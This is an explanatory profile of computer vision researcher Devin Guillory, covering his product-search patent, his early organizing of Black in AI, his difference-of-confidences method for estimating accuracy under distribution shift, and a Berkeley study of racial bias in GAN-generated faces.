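# Devin Guillory: computer vision research and organizing with Black in AI

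## What has Devin Guillory's career been, and what did he do in Black in AI?

Devin Guillory is a computer vision researcher who works on software that recognizes what is in a picture. He began in industry, building product search at the startup Blackbird Technologies and then at the online marketplace Etsy. He later moved to the University of California, Berkeley, where he finished a doctorate in 2026. Alongside that work, he helped build Black in AI, an organization that tries to increase the number of Black people in artificial intelligence, and in 2020 he wrote a paper on racism in the field, "Combating Anti-Blackness in the AI Community".

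### From robotics to product search

Guillory comes from Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and wanted to work in robotics from an early age but didn't know how to get into it. He told Nicole Halmi in *Role Models in AI*, an interview for the education nonprofit AI4ALL while he worked at Etsy, that his high school had no robotics club, so he took mathematics and some computer science instead. In college he learned that robotics has computing, electrical and mechanical sides, and he chose electrical engineering because he knew least about it. Through later course projects, such as building a robot that played a board game, he came to see vision as a hard and central problem.

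Guillory earned bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering at Stanford, according to *Devin Guillory*, a short biography on the website of R-RIGHTS, a research organization at Johns Hopkins University. He was later a founding engineer at Blackbird. The biography doesn't date his degrees or his arrival at Blackbird, but the team was at work by June 10, 2015, when it filed its first patent application, a provisional one titled "Deep Learning Search".

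Blackbird made search and recommendation software for online shops, and its patent filings show what was new in it. A shop's search engine can find a product only by what somebody has written about it. *Image and Text Data Hierarchical Classifiers* (Stanton, Raghavan and colleagues, 2016), the full patent application, which lists Guillory as one of four inventors, gives the example of a shopper who types "red desk". The merchant sells a red desk, but none of the top results is one, probably because the index lacks the right words for it. Blackbird's solution was to infer details the seller had left out from the product photograph and add them to the listing as tags.

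The software first reads the listing's text and downloads its photograph. A top-level classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, then identifies the broad kind of product. If it labels the product "jewelry" with enough confidence, the software runs a lower level of classifiers that handle only jewelry and can add tags such as "ring" or "gold". These classifiers don't run for a desk. Within a classifier, one neural network can process the photograph and a second the text, while a third combines their outputs to produce the tag, so the seller's words guide the image recognition. If a seller has entered only one color for a dress, the software can identify a second color or a pattern from the photograph. When a tag contradicts the seller's own data, a further step resolves the conflict. The tags and text then go into an inverted index, a table that links each word to the products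 it fits, so the search for "red desk" can find a match. The risk in this design is that a confident mistake by the top-level classifier sends the listing to the wrong lower-level classifiers.

Blackbird filed the full application in September 2015, and it became public in December 2016. Etsy received the patent almost seven years later, on November 7, 2023. Justia's *Patents Assigned to Etsy, Inc* lists it as number 11,809,393, with a new filing date of February 24, 2020. The title, inventors and abstract match those of the earlier application, though the patent's legal scope may be narrower, since applicants often trim their claims to win a grant. It is Guillory's only US patent through the end of 2025, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Devin Guillory*. The biography printed with the AI4ALL interview said he had "received a patent", but at that point he had only an application.

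The patent went to Etsy because Etsy had bought the company. Etsy (2016) announced the purchase on September 19 of that year, when its site had 40 million listings, and said it would use Blackbird's technology to make search faster and more personal. Blackbird's employees were to join Etsy. A spokesperson declined to give the price, according to VentureBeat's *Etsy buys machine learning and AI startup Blackbird to beef up search*, which also notes that this Blackbird is unrelated to the surveillance company of the same name that Raytheon acquired in 2014. Guillory has said he is especially proud of his work at Blackbird, a tiny startup where he was given projects he did not know how to do and learned by doing them.

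At Etsy he became a staff data scientist and served as technical lead on two teams. The search ranking team decides the order in which shoppers see results, and the computational advertising team handles promoted listings, which sellers pay to have shown more prominently. He told Halmi that his job was to get machine learning research into production by reading the literature, running experiments, adjusting algorithms, and deploying what had held up in offline tests. In December 2017 he presented a poster on one result, an ensemble method that combined the predictions of several models to predict how likely shoppers were to click on a promoted listing.

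### Berkeley and distribution shift

The R-RIGHTS biography describes Guillory as passionate about "areas where theory and practice diverge". One of these is the subject of his doctorate, distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that the two are alike, but often they are not. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives two examples. A diagnostic model trained at one hospital may perform poorly at another, where the patients and equipment differ, and a program that identifies animals may get them wrong in photographs taken under new conditions.

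Classifiers can lose accuracy even when the data changes only slightly. *From Distribution Shift to Kernel Methods*, another Berkeley dissertation, describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labeled images. The new sets follow the originals' method of construction as closely as possible, and the dissertation reports how much accuracy classifiers lost on them.

Whoever runs the model may not know how much accuracy it has lost. Measuring accuracy requires labels, the correct answers that people have recorded for each picture, and new data usually come without them. One of Guillory's Berkeley papers proposes estimating the loss from changes in the model's confidence.

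He had described the underlying problem to Halmi while still at Etsy. Wikipedia, he said, is a poor guide to how people write long fiction, tweets or emails, though it is so large that a developer might think it enough to build any language system on. He advised collecting varied data deliberately instead of taking whatever dataset was easiest to get. That helps with the kinds of variety a developer can foresee, but in the harder cases that nobody thought of, it matters to know how far a model's performance has dropped.

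Guillory's advisor at Berkeley was Trevor Darrell, a computer vision professor. The year he started is unclear. Black in AI (2018) still listed him under Etsy in the program for its workshop that December, while MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity*, published in 2021 or later, describes him as a Berkeley doctoral student. At Berkeley, he also worked on training models with fewer labels. He discussed this topic in a podcast episode, Audioboom's *Learning with Less, Invisible Labor and Combating Anti-Blackness*, along with his love of robotics and his 2020 paper, on which he had recently given a talk at the University of Toronto.

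His dissertation, "Accounting for Data Shifts in Vision Models", is listed with Darrell as advisor in *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), an outside website's list of that year's Berkeley theses. The Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab's own June 4 showcase of graduating doctoral students (BAIR, 2026) is better evidence that he finished, and it gives the same advisor and topic. Neither list has an abstract or a filing date.

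The showcase also listed each graduate's plans. Many of his classmates named an employer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Guillory's entry reads, "Building collaborative AI systems, looking for conspirators." That could mean a company, a research project or an open invitation. No reliable source names a job he has taken since.

Guillory's biography at R-RIGHTS is only weak evidence that he has a job at Johns Hopkins. Ebony McGee founded the group, whose name stands for Racial Revolutionary and Inclusive Guidance for Health Throughout STEM. She studies structural racism in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and works in Johns Hopkins's schools of education and public health, according to Rutgers' *Ebony McGee*. The group researches the experiences of Black, Latinx and Indigenous people in STEM and campaigns for policy changes, according to R-RIGHTS's *About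 Us*. Guillory's entry there lists no title or duties and still calls him a PhD student, so either it dates from before his graduation or nobody has updated it. He evidently has some connection with McGee's group, but what he does for it, if anything, is unknown.

### Building Black in AI

When Halmi asked what keeps technologists from taking in diverse perspectives, Guillory cited the field's lack of diverse people before he discussed data. He said that people with different backgrounds catch different problems. Black in AI was an attempt to make the field more diverse.

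Black in AI goes back to the 2016 meeting in Barcelona of NeurIPS (then called NIPS), the largest academic conference in machine learning. According to the organization's own history, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru counted six Black people, including herself, among 5,500 attendees. The MacArthur Foundation puts attendance at 8,500. Gebru wrote to a small group of Black researchers who shared her frustration, and the email discussion grew into a Facebook group and then an organization. Black in AI became a membership body in 2017 and completed its registration as a US nonprofit in 2018.

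Black in AI's first public event was a workshop alongside NIPS in Long Beach, California, on the afternoon of December 8, 2017. Microsoft (2017) described its aim as increasing the presence of Black people in AI, both for diversity and to prevent bias in data. Researchers submitted abstracts of up to two pages, and at least two reviewers read each one. NIPS had sold out, but people could attend the workshop without a conference ticket.

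Guillory's most visible job that year was raising money. In a GoFundMe appeal on behalf of Black in AI, he wrote that the workshop would host over 200 Black researchers from 23 countries and five continents, and he asked for donations toward their travel (Guillory, 2017). He explained that some of the organizers were paying those costs themselves and that he wanted to reimburse them. The workshop had corporate sponsors, with Facebook, Microsoft and Google at the top of the list, and it offered travel grants, but Black in AI (2017) warned applicants that a grant might not cover everything and that some people might not get one.

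His figures were a forecast made before the event. The poster list gives them some support, at least on geography. Its 77 entries include presenters from institutions in Ethiopia, Uganda, South Africa, Morocco and Brazil, as well as from American universities and companies. Among them were Guillory's study of clicks at Etsy (number 49) and an evaluation of gender classification software by Joy Buolamwini of MIT (number 51), the sort of work on bias that the organizers had hoped to attract. In TWIML's *Black in AI 2018* (2018), the host of a machine learning podcast also recalled participants at the event from all over the world, but gave no number.

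Blavity's *Workshop in California seeks to increase presence of Black people* reported that, before the workshop opened, people in the technology industry attacked it as segregation as news of it spread on social media. The charge was wrong about attendance, because the call for papers invited people of all races. It was a little more accurate about the program, since presenters had to be Black researchers, though their coauthors, including first authors, could be of any background. The rule put Black researchers in front of attendees such as Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who was then the only Black engineer at her startup and was thinking of leaving the field. Raji, who went on to investigate AI systems for bias, told the MacArthur Foundation that at the workshop she saw, for the first time, people who looked like her and had succeeded in the field.

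Guillory held no formal office in 2017. The workshop's six co-chairs were Gebru, Rediet Abebe, Sarah Brown, Moustapha Cisse, Sanmi Koyejo and Lyne Tchapmi. He was also not on the 40-person program committee that reviewed the abstracts.

A year later Guillory was on both lists. The second workshop took place in Montreal on December 7, 2018, and ran for a full day instead of an afternoon. He was one of ten co-chairs, and the program committee had nearly doubled, to 78 people. The organizers now welcomed position papers and demonstrations, and the call for papers no longer required a Black presenter, though it still encouraged Black researchers in particular to submit. Guillory's employer, Etsy, had not sponsored the first workshop but was a silver sponsor of the second. There is no record of whether he arranged this.

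Accounts differ on Guillory's role in founding Black in AI. The organization names Gebru and Abebe, a computer scientist who later joined the Berkeley faculty, as its two co-founders and does not mention him. The MacArthur Foundation writes that Gebru, Abebe, Guillory and others turned the small email chain into Black in AI. The foundation gave the group $10,000 in 2018, $150,000 in 2019 and $300,000 in 2020, and its article relies heavily on interviews with the group's leaders. It is therefore not a detached source, but it is also unlikely to have picked Guillory's name at random. The two accounts are compatible if Gebru and Abebe conceived the organization and Guillory was one of the handful who got it running, which the workshop records also suggest. He can safely be described as an early organizer, but calling him a co-founder goes further than the organization itself does.

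His formal role seems to have been short. Black in AI (2020) does not list him among that year's workshop organizers, and he is not on the organization's current board or staff. Koyejo, a co-chair in both 2017 and 2018, has been its president since 2021. In Stanford Engineering's *Sanmi Koyejo*, Koyejo says the group has roughly 5,000 members. Travel remains one of its main expenses, and the group reports spending more than $2 million to get over 400 people to major conferences.

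## How can a vision model's accuracy be estimated on unfamiliar data?

Guillory's interest in distribution shift comes partly from his experience fixing vision systems that failed. In ICCV Daily's *Devin’s picks of the day* (2021), a magazine column for attendees of a computer vision conference, he wrote that he had spent his "fair share of time responding to breaking cases of vision systems". He wanted to build systems that could identify where they might fail and correct themselves.

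*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), the paper he was presenting that day, addressed the first half of this aim by proposing a way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. Guillory wrote it with Sayna Ebrahimi and Trevor Darrell of Berkeley, Vaishaal Shankar of Amazon and Ludwig Schmidt of the Toyota Research Institute.

### From average confidence to DoC

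Labeling images is expensive. To check an X-ray classifier, a hospital would need a radiologist to label a large sample of images, and then a new sample whenever the equipment or the patients changed. The classifier's output costs almost nothing to collect. For each image, it includes a probability for every possible answer, and the probability of the top answer is the classifier's confidence.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Such a model's accuracy on a set of images equals its average confidence over that set. But modern neural networks are often overconfident, and the usual corrections, such as rescaling the probabilities to fit familiar data, seldom work under distribution shift, so average confidence usually overestimates accuracy on unfamiliar data.

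Guillory and his coauthors looked instead at how far confidence falls. They defined the difference of confidences (DoC) as follows:

DoC = average confidence on familiar data − average confidence on new data

The simplest way to use it is to assume that accuracy falls by the same amount:

estimated accuracy on new data = accuracy on familiar data − DoC

Suppose a hypothetical classifier is right 76% of the time on familiar data, and its average confidence is 80% on that data and 65% on new data. Average confidence alone would give an accuracy estimate of 65% on the new data. The difference of confidences (DoC) is 80 − 65 = 15 points, so the direct DoC estimate is 76 − 15 = 61%.

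The two estimates differ by four points, the amount by which the classifier was overconfident on familiar data (80 − 76). The direct version of DoC amounts to subtracting this overconfidence from the average confidence on new data. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, but its overconfidence has to stay about the same. If it has grown from 4 points to 14 on the new images, the true accuracy is 51% and the DoC estimate is 10 points too high.

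In the second version, the developer estimates the relationship between confidence and accuracy instead of assuming it, using calibration sets, which are labeled datasets that differ from the familiar data in some way. The developer calculates the DoC and the actual loss of accuracy for each set, then fits a regression line. For new unlabeled data, the developer calculates the DoC and uses the line to predict the loss. If accuracy in the calibration sets fell by 1.2 points for every point of DoC, the invented classifier's DoC of 15 would mean a loss of 18 points and an accuracy of 58%. This version can allow for overconfidence that grows with the shift, provided it grows in the same way on the new data.

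### The 2021 experiments

Guillory and colleagues tested DoC on 12 networks trained on ImageNet. They count these as 12 architectures, although three are distinctive for their training rather than their design. The developers of those three used distorted images in training to make them more robust.

The unfamiliar data included both synthetic and natural shifts. A program produces a synthetic shift by altering the original pictures, for example by blurring them. A natural shift comes from how people collected the pictures. The six natural test sets included video frames, sketches, artistic renditions and new photographs gathered using ImageNet's original procedure.

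Developers can easily make calibration sets from synthetic shifts because an altered picture keeps its label. The researchers mainly tested whether a regression fitted only on synthetic shifts would work on natural ones. They also kept similar shifts in the same group, so that the regression wasn't fitted on near copies of the shifts used to test it.

The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and true accuracy. An error of 0.05 is five percentage points.

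| Test data | Assuming no drop | Average confidence | DoC with regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six natural shifts | 0.23 | 0.092 | 0.050 |
| New synthetic corruptions | 0.33 | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.87 | 0.476 | 0.389 |

On natural shifts, DoC with regression reduced error by almost half compared with average confidence. The direct version of DoC, which used no calibration sets, had an error of 0.072, between those of the other two methods.

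The researchers also tested existing measures of distribution shift. One of these, Fréchet distance, summarizes a network's internal features for each dataset and calculates how far apart the summaries are. Another approach trains a second classifier to tell familiar images from new ones, on the theory that the easier this is, the larger the shift. None of these measures beat plain average confidence on natural shifts, and the second-classifier approach was not clearly better than assuming that accuracy hadn't dropped.

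On synthetic shifts, by contrast, Fréchet distance tied with DoC at 0.039, and nearly every method beat average confidence. Tests on synthetic corruptions alone would therefore have given little reason to prefer DoC. Guillory and his coauthors suggest that the older measures may mostly capture information useful for synthetic shifts, or that a regression fitted on synthetic data may be unable to learn how those measures relate to accuracy on natural data.

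DoC estimates for a single network, ResNet-101, were also more accurate than the average confidence of a deep ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. An earlier large study had found that ensembles gave the most reliable confidence under distribution shift, but they need more computation because a developer has to train and run every network.

DoC did worse than average confidence on two of the eight synthetic corruptions, defocus blur and Gaussian blur, and the paper leaves the reason open. Its gains also shrank for networks trained with AugMix, a technique that mixes distorted copies of pictures into the training data, and disappeared for a network that combined AugMix with a second technique of this kind. These networks had already learned to handle distortions, so their responses to the synthetic calibration sets were probably a poor guide to their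 responses to a natural shift. This weakness matters because developers who worry about distribution shift are the most likely to train their models this way.

Some natural shifts were also much harder than others. DoC cut the estimation error by nearly half on each of them, but its error on sketches and renditions was still larger than the error from using average confidence on the other natural sets.

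The hardest case was ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. DoC's accuracy estimates there were off by an average of 39 percentage points, too much to be useful for deciding whether to deploy a model. Fitting the regression on natural shifts instead of synthetic ones reduced the average error to 29.3 points. But people have to label natural calibration sets, and the method is meant to avoid that expense.

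Guillory and his coauthors described the problem as "far from solved". They also suggested using DoC to decide which data to collect, since a large drop in confidence could point to the kinds of pictures a model handles poorly. Developers could use this to follow the advice Guillory had given at Etsy to deliberately collect varied data.

### How DoC compares with later methods

Researchers still use DoC as a baseline, though newer methods usually beat it on images. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared their method with nine others on 18 groups of shifted images. The direct DoC estimate was off by an average of 12.70 percentage points, slightly more than the 12.30 points for the average confidence method.

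The two methods nearly tied, and on natural variants of CIFAR-10 they had the same error, 11.54 points. This suggests that these networks were close to calibrated on familiar data, which left DoC almost nothing to subtract. Most of the overconfidence presumably appeared only after the shift, where DoC can't correct it.

The new method blends the original classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images paired with text, and then measures how well the classifier agrees with the blend. Its average error was 6.53 points. But on handwritten digits its error was 12.42 points, while DoC had the lowest error of any method, 1.96 points.

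Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is a more direct competitor because it needs the same information as direct DoC. ATC sets a confidence cutoff so that the share of familiar pictures above it equals the model's accuracy on those pictures. For the invented classifier, 76% of familiar pictures would be above the cutoff, and the estimated accuracy on new pictures would be the share of them above it. ATC's average error in the same test was about 8.5 points.

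The gap was wider in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026), which used data where some classes were much rarer than others. Across three image classification tasks, including one on skin lesions with test images from several institutions, DoC's error was 10.40 points and ATC's was 4.38. A model trained on imbalanced data tends to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction doesn't suit both. But correcting each class separately only reduced DoC's error to 9.76 points.

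Confidence is also a poor guide to a common kind of failure, in which a model confidently puts nearly everything into a few classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tested 12 label-free measures, including the nuclear norm, which is high when predictions are both confident and spread over many classes. They used R², where 1 is a perfect fit, to measure how closely each one tracked a model's accuracy across datasets. The nuclear norm averaged 0.984, DoC 0.865 and average confidence 0.863. The last two are bound to be close because, for any one model, the direct DoC estimate is average confidence minus a constant.

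That constant matters when someone compares several models on the same data, since some are more overconfident than others. When Deng and colleagues ranked models on variants of ImageNet, DoC's ranking had an average correlation of 0.935 with the true one, the same as the nuclear norm's and well above the 0.809 for average confidence. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides used to test tumor detection, DoC's ranking was little better than random, with a correlation of 0.046, while the nuclear norm's correlation was 0.772.

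DoC still tracked accuracy when Deng's team made some classes much rarer in the test data, while the nuclear norm became less reliable when the imbalance was severe. This is compatible with DoC's poor result on skin lesions and the other unbalanced tasks, because the imbalance in those tasks was in the training data, and because an estimate can rise and fall with accuracy while always being too high.

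DoC's worst result is on radar data. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained each detector on one recording of the sea and tested it on 70 others, made at different hours and in different conditions. They averaged the errors so that severe failures counted as much as mild ones. In the simplest task, deciding whether a target was present, the direct DoC estimate was off by 31.45 points, while their method was off by 2.17. Their method compares the detector's predictions with the mix of classes in its training data, so it would presumably do worse if the real mix changed a lot.

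Radar echoes differ from photographs, so the size of the gap may not carry over. The results are still a reason for caution, because the errors of all the confidence-based methods grew as the detectors got worse. An operator relying on DoC would have had the least reliable estimates when the detectors were performing worst and a warning was most needed.

These four studies all used the direct version of DoC, although the regression version had done better in 2021 and can, in principle, learn that overconfidence grows with the shift. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) tested the regression version, but on text and tabular data. One set of tests applied classifiers trained on one kind of review, such as film reviews, to another kind, such as reviews of businesses. DoC had the best average rank there, though its lead over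 ATC was not statistically significant. In another set, where the class proportions changed, DoC came a close second to a method designed for that situation.

Moreo called DoC's performance "unexpectedly good" but acknowledged that the method may have had an advantage because its calibration sets imitated the type of shift in the test. A developer often won't know what type of shift to expect. For images, the direct version is hard to recommend over ATC, which needs no extra data and usually makes smaller errors. The regression version may be more competitive if the developer can find calibration sets that resemble the real shift.

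### Adapting models and recognizing actions

Several of Guillory's other papers were about the second half of his aim, getting models to work on new data. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists five vision papers by him from 2020 to 2023, apart from DoC and a study of generated faces. He was not the first author of any of those five.

*Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains* (2023), led by Lisa Dunlap, addresses cases where a developer has images from one domain, such as photographs of birds, but none from another, such as paintings of birds. The method uses a model that represents images and text in the same numerical space. It uses the difference between descriptions such as "photos of birds" and "paintings of birds" to transform the photographs' representations into approximations of those that paintings would produce, then trains a classifier on the original and transformed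 representations. Classifiers trained this way, without any images from the new domain, outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on four benchmarks that combined familiar and new domains.

A developer who has images from the new domain but few labels has to choose what to label first. *Hyperbolic Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift* (2023), by Luca Franco, Paolo Mandica, Guillory and others, presents a method for choosing. Labeling for semantic segmentation is very slow because every pixel needs a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian". The method represents pixels in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry, and uses a pixel's distance from the center to help judge how much the model would learn from a label for it. With 1% of the pixels labeled, it did better than models adapted with full labels.

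Colorado Reed led *Self-Supervised Pretraining Improves Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2022), which is also about doing more with fewer labels. In self-supervised pretraining, a model learns general visual features from unlabeled pictures before being trained for a particular task. Pretraining from scratch is slow, so Reed, Guillory and their coauthors started with a model already pretrained on a large general dataset, then pretrained it again on pictures closer to the final task. In tests on 16 datasets, training converged up to 80 times faster and accuracy improved.

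The remaining two papers are about recognizing actions in video. Zhekun Luo was first author of both, with Darrell and Huijuan Xu among the coauthors. *Weakly-Supervised Action Localization with Expectation-Maximization Multi-Instance Learning* (2020) presents a method for finding when an action happens in a video, using training labels that name the actions but don't give their times. The method alternates between guessing which segments contain the action and retraining the model on those guesses. It achieved the best results at the time on two standard benchmarks.

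*Disentangled Action Recognition with Knowledge Bases* (2022) presents a model that learns to recognize an action's verb and noun separately, such as "open" and "door". The model uses outside databases of general knowledge to determine which pairs make sense, so it can recognize combinations that never appeared in its training videos. It set a new best result on Charades, a collection of videos of everyday activities at home.

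## Does racial bias in generated faces come from the data or the method?

Most of Guillory's research, including his work on distribution shift, deals with models that recognize what is in a picture, but in 2022 he was last author of a study of models that make pictures. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* examined whether racial imbalance in generated faces comes only from the training photographs or also from the method used to generate them. Vongani Maluleke and Neerja Thakkar led the work at Berkeley, and Darrell was among the coauthors.

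"Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race" found that image generators copied the racial mix of their training data, and that a common setting for improving image quality made the mix more lopsided. People also judged the generated white faces to be more realistic than the Black ones, but the researchers couldn't establish why.

### Three kinds of bias

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. As the discriminator gets better at spotting fakes, the generator has to make more convincing ones.

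Maluleke and colleagues distinguished three kinds of bias in such a system:

- Data distribution bias: the generator reproduces an imbalance that is already in its training data.
- Symmetric algorithmic bias: the method makes an imbalance worse, whichever group is in the minority.
- Asymmetric algorithmic bias: the method affects some groups differently from others.

Suppose a training set of faces is 80% white and 20% Black. A generator that produces 20% Black faces has only reproduced the imbalance in the data. If it produces 10% Black faces, and would also produce 10% white faces after training on the reverse mix, the bias is symmetric. The bias is asymmetric if the share of Black faces shrinks when they are the minority but the share of white faces would not.

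The remedy depends on the kind of bias. Balanced training data should fix an imbalance copied from the data. It should also prevent symmetric bias, which occurs only when one group is a minority in the data, but it might have no effect on asymmetric bias.

### The experiment

The researchers used StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN known for realistic faces. They trained three generators, each on 12,000 faces from FairFace, a collection of photographs labeled by race, age and gender. One training set was 80% Black and 20% white, one was evenly split, and one was 20% Black and 80% white. Because they set these proportions themselves, they could compare the racial mix of each training set with that of the faces its generator produced. They also studied a generator trained on FFHQ, 70,000 Flickr photographs that many developers use to build face generators.

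The researchers paid 59 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to label the faces by race. Three people answered each question, and the researchers threw out the work of anyone who failed hidden test questions. They used an automatic classifier for larger batches. It matched FairFace's labels 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the annotators, but it had an advantage because much of its training data came from FairFace.

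### Perceived race as a measure

A generated face isn't a real person's, so it has no racial identity. The researchers instead measured perceived race, the race that annotators assign to a face. They chose perceived race over skin tone partly because FairFace's creators had found that skin color alone doesn't separate racial categories. They also merged FairFace's seven categories into three (Black, white, and neither) because annotators seldom confused Black faces with white ones.

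The "neither" category puts East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, Middle Eastern and Latino faces together, so the study offers little evidence about any one of these groups. The study has no category for people of more than one race. How people perceive race also depends on where they live, but the researchers didn't collect information about the annotators' backgrounds.

The three FairFace training sets contained only faces labeled Black or white, but annotators put about a third of the generated faces under "neither" or "cannot determine". The researchers excluded these faces when they compared racial mixes.

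Counting faces by race can also miss differences in skin tone. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured the skin lightness of generated faces on a scale from 0 to 100. Faces classified as Black averaged 31.5 in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 50.1 in images from Google's Imagen 4 Fast.

### Copied data and truncation

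The generators closely reproduced the racial mix of their training data. Among faces that annotators labeled Black or white, the Black share was 20.7% for the generator trained on 20% Black faces, 51.3% for the one trained on 50% and 78.4% for the one trained on 80%. Each result matched the training share to within the margin of error of three to four points, so the study would have detected a large amplification of the imbalance but could have missed a small one.

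In a random sample of 1,000 photographs from FFHQ, a popular face dataset, annotators labeled 69% of the faces white, 4% Black and 27% neither. Black faces also made up about 4% of the output of a generator trained on FFHQ.

That was before truncation, a setting that developers often use to get cleaner images. StyleGAN turns random numbers into a point in an internal space, then turns that point into a face. Truncation moves every point toward the average point. At a level of 1 the points don't move, and at 0 the generator makes the same average face every time. Levels in between produce images with fewer flaws but less variety. Annotators preferred FFHQ-style faces truncated to 0.5 over untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons.

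At that level, however, the Black share of the generated faces fell from 4% to 0%. When most of the training faces are white, the average face looks white too, and moving other faces toward it removes the features that made them different from it.

The researchers used the classifier to label 10,000 faces at each of 11 truncation levels. As truncation increased, the output of the generator trained on 80% Black faces shifted in the opposite direction, becoming more heavily Black. Truncation therefore fits the definition of symmetric algorithmic bias. Maluleke and colleagues recommended balanced training data and asked researchers to disclose how much truncation they use.

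### The quality gap

The researchers measured quality as realism, not attractiveness. They showed annotators two images, asked which was more likely to be fake, and counted the other as preferred. They used 54,000 of these comparisons to rank 3,000 faces made by the three FairFace generators. Black and white faces each made up about a third of the total, but white faces made up 48% of the top quarter and 15% of the bottom quarter, while Black faces made up 26% of the top and 32% of the bottom.

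More Black training data narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The paper's supplement gives the raw counts for pairs of one white and one Black face from the same generator. Annotators preferred the white face about 60% of the time when the training set was mostly white or evenly split, and 55% of the time when it was mostly Black.

The paper is inconsistent about whether faces of each race look better when that race is well represented in training. According to the abstract, the best images of a given race come from generators trained on plenty of faces of that race. According to the introduction, this is true of white faces, but the quality of Black faces stays constant.

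Their ranking can mostly answer this question. The table shows what share of the top-ranked faces of each race came from the generator trained mostly on that race. The researchers adjusted the shares for the number of such faces each generator would be expected to make, so 33% means that generator had no advantage.

| Faces counted, by race | Black faces from the mostly Black generator | White faces from the mostly white generator |
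|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 49% | 71% |
| Top 25 | 57% | 62% |
| Top 50 | 45% | 42% |
| Top 100 | 37% | 33% |
| Top 500 | 35% | 31% |

The abstract is right about the very best images, for both races. But the evidence is limited, because the mostly white generator produced only one of the top 10 Black faces and two of the top 25, and one or two more would have changed the percentages a lot. In the top 500, about half of all the faces of each race, the advantage almost disappears. So "constant" is a fair description for Black faces in general. The introduction's contrast between the races is harder to support from these figures, although the authors report an advantage for white faces in a separate analysis of the full ranking.

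### Why the cause of the gap is unclear

The preference for white faces could come from the generator, the photographs it learned from, or the annotators. To test for the preference without the generator, the researchers showed annotators 1,700 pairs of real photographs from FairFace. The annotators preferred the white face 55.2% of the time (± 2.3 points), so at least part of the preference comes from something other than the generator.

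But this test couldn't show whether the gap came from the photographs or the annotators. The photographs of Black people may have been worse, perhaps because cameras captured darker skin less well. The annotators may also have been better at judging faces of their own race, a known effect in psychology, and nobody knows what race they were. The generator could also have widened the existing gap, and the 60% preference for white faces from the evenly trained generator is weak evidence that it did. Separating the three causes would require photographs matched for lighting and camera, and annotators of known backgrounds.

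Later work on a related GAN gives some reason to suspect the method. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) studied the discriminator of StyleGAN3, which has the same design as StyleGAN2's. They had it score all the FFHQ photographs for realism. None of the 100 highest-scoring faces was labeled Black, while Black was the most common label among the 100 lowest.

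The makeup of the training data doesn't fully explain the discriminator's bias. It scored brighter images higher even though very bright ones were uncommon in FFHQ, and many of the highest-scoring faces had pink hair, which is also rare. Because a generator learns by producing images that the discriminator scores highly, it could pick up the same bias. Grissom and colleagues didn't test whether this made the generated faces worse, so their finding makes an algorithmic cause more plausible but doesn't show that one produced the gap in the Berkeley study.

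### Do newer generators copy or amplify?

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. They have a setting called guidance, which makes an image follow the user's prompt more closely but reduces variety. Maluleke and colleagues suggested testing whether guidance has the same effect as truncation.

The bias appears to come from both. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a diffusion model without guidance follows its training data, and that stronger guidance moves its output further toward the majority group. This happened even in models that other researchers had adjusted to be fairer, because those adjustments were made for a single guidance level.

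Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found in *How I Met Your Bias* that the same trained model can reduce or amplify a bias in its training data, depending on its settings. They trained a model on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The generated faces followed this pattern less strictly than the training data did when guidance was weak and there were fewer sampling steps, and more strictly when guidance was strong. The experiment concerned gender and age, so it is only indirect evidence about race.

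Annotators' tastes can also become part of the method, because developers now train scoring models on people's choices between images, then use the scores to improve a generator's output. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with images of people of different races and adjusted them to get higher scores, using prompts that didn't mention race. After adjustment with two of these scoring models, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labeled more than 80% of the Black subjects white. Human preferences may not be the only cause, since CLIP, which wasn't trained on people's rankings, also tended to score Black faces lowest.

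Direct evidence of racial bias in commercial image generators is easier to find than direct evidence of its cause. Mucher and colleagues gave three generators 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and made 100 images for each. All three underrepresented Black faces compared with US census figures. Imagen 4 Fast did so most severely. Only 172 of its images were classified as Black, and it fell short of the Black census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%. But a comparison with the census can't show whether a model copied an imbalance from its training data or made it worse.

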